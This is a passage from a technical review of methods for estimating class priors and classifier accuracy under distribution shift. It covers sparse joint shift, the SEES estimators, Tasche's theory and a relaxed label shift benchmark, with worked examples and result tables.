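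The ranking of methods for estimating priors was nearly reversed between the two kinds of shift. On the mixed reviews, counting the predicted labels tended to beat soft inversion, EM and KDEy, the three methods that did best under label shift. Moreo concludes that users need to be fairly sure which shift they face, and calls for more research on detecting its type. The limits on tests described above apply to that research too.

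### When labels and a few features shift together

Between label shift and an arbitrary change lies an assumption that Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call sparse joint shift. It allows the class priors to change together with a few of the features. Write x_I for the shifted features and x_R for the rest. The assumption is

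Q(x_R | x_I, y) = P(x_R | x_I, y)

with at most m features in x_I. If m is zero, this is ordinary label shift. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. After two years, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but among those who leave in a given state, the other features look as they did before.

For a feature with a few possible values, the assumption means that label shift holds separately for each value. This can resolve the ambiguity in the two-score example. Suppose the clinic records whether a patient was referred by a doctor or walked in. Recall on positives is 0.95 for referred patients and 0.45 for walk-ins, and the false positive rate is 0.30 for both. In the source, 90% of positives were referred, so overall recall is 0.90. In the target, only 30% of positives were referred, so overall recall drops to 0.60. Half the negatives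 were referred in both the source and the target.

Inversion within each group now recovers everything:

| Group | Share of target | High scores in group | Estimated positives | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 40% | 54.4% | 37.5% | 0.79 |
| Walk-in | 60% | 38.8% | 58.3% | 0.55 |
| All | 100% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 0.65 |

Among walk-ins, for example, the share of positives is (0.3875 − 0.30) / (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.583. The total of 50% positives and the accuracy of 0.65 are both correct, whereas inversion on the pooled data gave 25% and 0.75. However, the estimate is less precise, because dividing by 0.15 magnifies any sampling error among the walk-ins almost sevenfold.

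Here we knew which feature had shifted. Chen and colleagues prove that the unlabelled target data can also reveal the feature, under a condition on what the other features say about the label. Let I be the true set of shifted features and J any rival set of at most m features. If both explanations fit the target, their weights w_I and w_J on the source items must satisfy

Σ_y P(x, y) [w_I(x_I, y) − w_J(x_J, y)] = 0

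for every input x. Hold the features in I and J fixed and let the others vary. If the functions P(x, y) for the different classes are then linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the equation can hold only if every bracket is zero. The two explanations are then the same.

The remaining features must therefore still separate the classes once the features in I and J are known, which is why the shift has to be sparse. If m is more than half the number of features, I and J together can cover all of them, leaving none to distinguish the explanations.

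The theorem also assumes that the real shift is sparse. When half the positives look like negatives on every feature, a label shift to 25% positives fits the data perfectly and counts as a sparse joint shift with no shifted features. A method built on this assumption could estimate the accuracy as 0.75, the same wrong value as before.

### The SEES estimators

Chen and colleagues turn the idea into a framework called SEES, which searches for weights w(x_I, y) that make the labelled source data resemble the target. The accuracy estimate is the weighted share of correct predictions on the source:

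estimated accuracy = mean of w(x_I, y) × [1 if the prediction is right, 0 if not]

The chosen features also serve as an explanation of the shift, for instance that the change involves age.

SEES-d handles features with discrete values. For every candidate set I of m features, it finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences

[Q(x_K, ŷ) − Σ_y w(x_I, y) P(x_K, ŷ, y)]²

over small groups K of 2m features that include I. It keeps the candidate set with the smallest sum. With m = 0, only the predicted labels remain, and the terms in the brackets are the equations of confusion-matrix inversion. Under suitable conditions, the method finds the right features with high probability, and the error in the weights shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample sizes.

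SEES-c, designed for continuous features, maximizes

mean over target items of log Σ_y P(y|x) w(x, y)

together with a term meant to keep the number of shifted features small. The expression is the likelihood that EM maximizes, except that the prior ratio of each class can now vary with the features. SEES-c takes P(y|x) from the classifier, so poor calibration could mislead it much as it misleads EM.

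In a case study with Israeli COVID-19 test records, the classifier predicted whether a person would test positive. In the source data, 40% of both young and old people tested positive. In the simulated target, the rate was 50% among the young and 80% among the old. With equal numbers in each age group, the share of old people among the positives rises from 50% to 62%, so label shift does not hold. Covariate shift does not hold either, because people of the same age now have a different chance of testing positive.

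The table shows the estimated change in accuracy. KLIEP and DLU both weight source items to match the target under covariate shift, and DLU does this with a classifier trained to tell source from target items.

| Method | Estimated change (points) |
|---|---|
| True change | 15.5 |
| SEES-d | 16.7 |
| SEES-c | 18.4 |
| Inversion (BBSE) | 26.3 |
| KLIEP | 1.6 |
| DLU | 0.4 |

SEES-d also identified age as the shifted feature, although the age distribution had not changed and the distributions of most other features had. Its estimate is less stable than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues report a variance of 0.0033 over 200 repetitions and call it small, but that is a standard deviation of almost six percentage points, compared with under two for inversion and about 0.4 for SEES-c.

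Tests on US census data used shifts that nobody had simulated. The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees on one place or year and estimated the change in accuracy on another. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points:

| Task and source of the shift | SEES-c | SEES-d | Inversion (BBSE) | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, across three states and Puerto Rico | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
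| Income, across four states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Health insurance in Iowa, across three years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The headline improvement of 66% compares SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance data. SEES-c reduced the error by 44%, 37% and 19% compared with the better of the two older methods on each task. On the insurance data, SEES-d was slightly worse than inversion. The table omits the simplest estimate, that accuracy has not changed, so it is unclear how much of the actual change in accuracy the methods captured.

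Under pure label shift, where the extra flexibility of SEES is not needed, both versions did slightly worse than inversion. SEES-d also requires the user to choose m. When three features had shifted in the COVID-19 data, values of m from two to five gave similar errors. Values further from three gave larger errors, but still smaller than those of inversion.

### Later theory of sparse joint shift

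Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, generalizes the idea so that it also covers shifts in a function of the features, such as the overall length of the feature vector. He shows that if the assumption holds for one set of features, it holds for every larger set. A cautious user might therefore allow many features to shift, but each addition leaves fewer features to identify the answer.

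Tasche also extends the correction of probabilities that EM uses. Under sparse joint shift, a ratio that depends on the shifted features takes the place of the prior ratio q_j / p_j:

Q(y = j | x_I) / P(y = j | x_I)

In the clinic, referred patients would have one pair of ratios and walk-ins another. His condition for identifying the target is also a version of confusion-matrix inversion, and it requires an invertible matrix at every value of these features. With two classes and the classifier's exact probabilities, the condition fails if these features hold all the information the inputs contain about the label, because the other features then add no evidence about how the labels have changed.

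Sparse joint shift and covariate shift can hold together. For example, both hold if the clinic sees more walk-ins but each group of patients is otherwise the same as before. According to Tasche, the two shifts are either both present or both absent if the matrix condition holds and the other features have the same distribution as before, given the shifted ones. The second requirement can be checked without labels. When both requirements are met and there is reason to believe that one of the shifts holds, he suggests preferring covariate shift because it is easier to handle.

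The check cannot provide that reason, because a target can pass it when neither assumption is true. Tasche constructs such a target by leaving the features as required and changing the label probabilities given the features. He also reports inconsistencies in both SEES algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution, and proposes improvements.

### Prior estimates on natural data

Sparse joint shift suits tables with named features better than photographs, where a new camera can alter every pixel. Garg and colleagues study a looser assumption, relaxed label shift, in which the priors can change freely and the inputs within each class can change a little:

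max over classes y of D(P(x|y), Q(x|y)) ≤ ε

where D is some measure of distance between distributions and ε is small. They do not fix D or ε in their experiments. Instead, they take 14 datasets that already contain natural variation, such as satellite images from different regions, tissue samples from different hospitals, and patient records from different years. They then resample the target classes with Dirichlet priors of varying severity. This produces 560 pairs of source and target, in which both the priors and the inputs within each class can differ.

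The benchmark mainly tests methods that retrain a classifier with unlabelled target data. Most of them helped when the priors stayed about the same but often did worse than no adaptation when the priors changed severely. Two corrections recovered much of the lost accuracy. One balances the classes during training, using the classifier's own predictions as labels for the target data. The other multiplies the final probabilities by estimated target priors and rescales them. Together they often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the priors changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the priors stayed the same.

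The estimated priors came from RLLS, EM or an average of the classifier's predictions. The first two have guarantees only under exact label shift, but their estimates were still useful when the priors had changed a lot. When the priors had changed little or not at all, correcting for the estimated priors slightly reduced the accuracy of some methods on images. The error caused by the altered inputs can easily hide a small real change.

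Better classifiers gave better estimates of the class proportions. On image and tabular data, RLLS had a smaller error with a classifier adapted to the target than with one trained only on the source. On text, adaptation made little difference and often did slight harm. The quality of the estimates also depended on how the inputs had changed, and Garg and colleagues call for a mathematical account of this.

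These results are more encouraging for correcting predictions than for estimating accuracy. A correction can help as long as the estimated priors are closer to the truth than the old ones. Estimating accuracy also requires the classifier's recall for each class on the target data, and the benchmark does not test whether the recalls measured on the source data still hold there.
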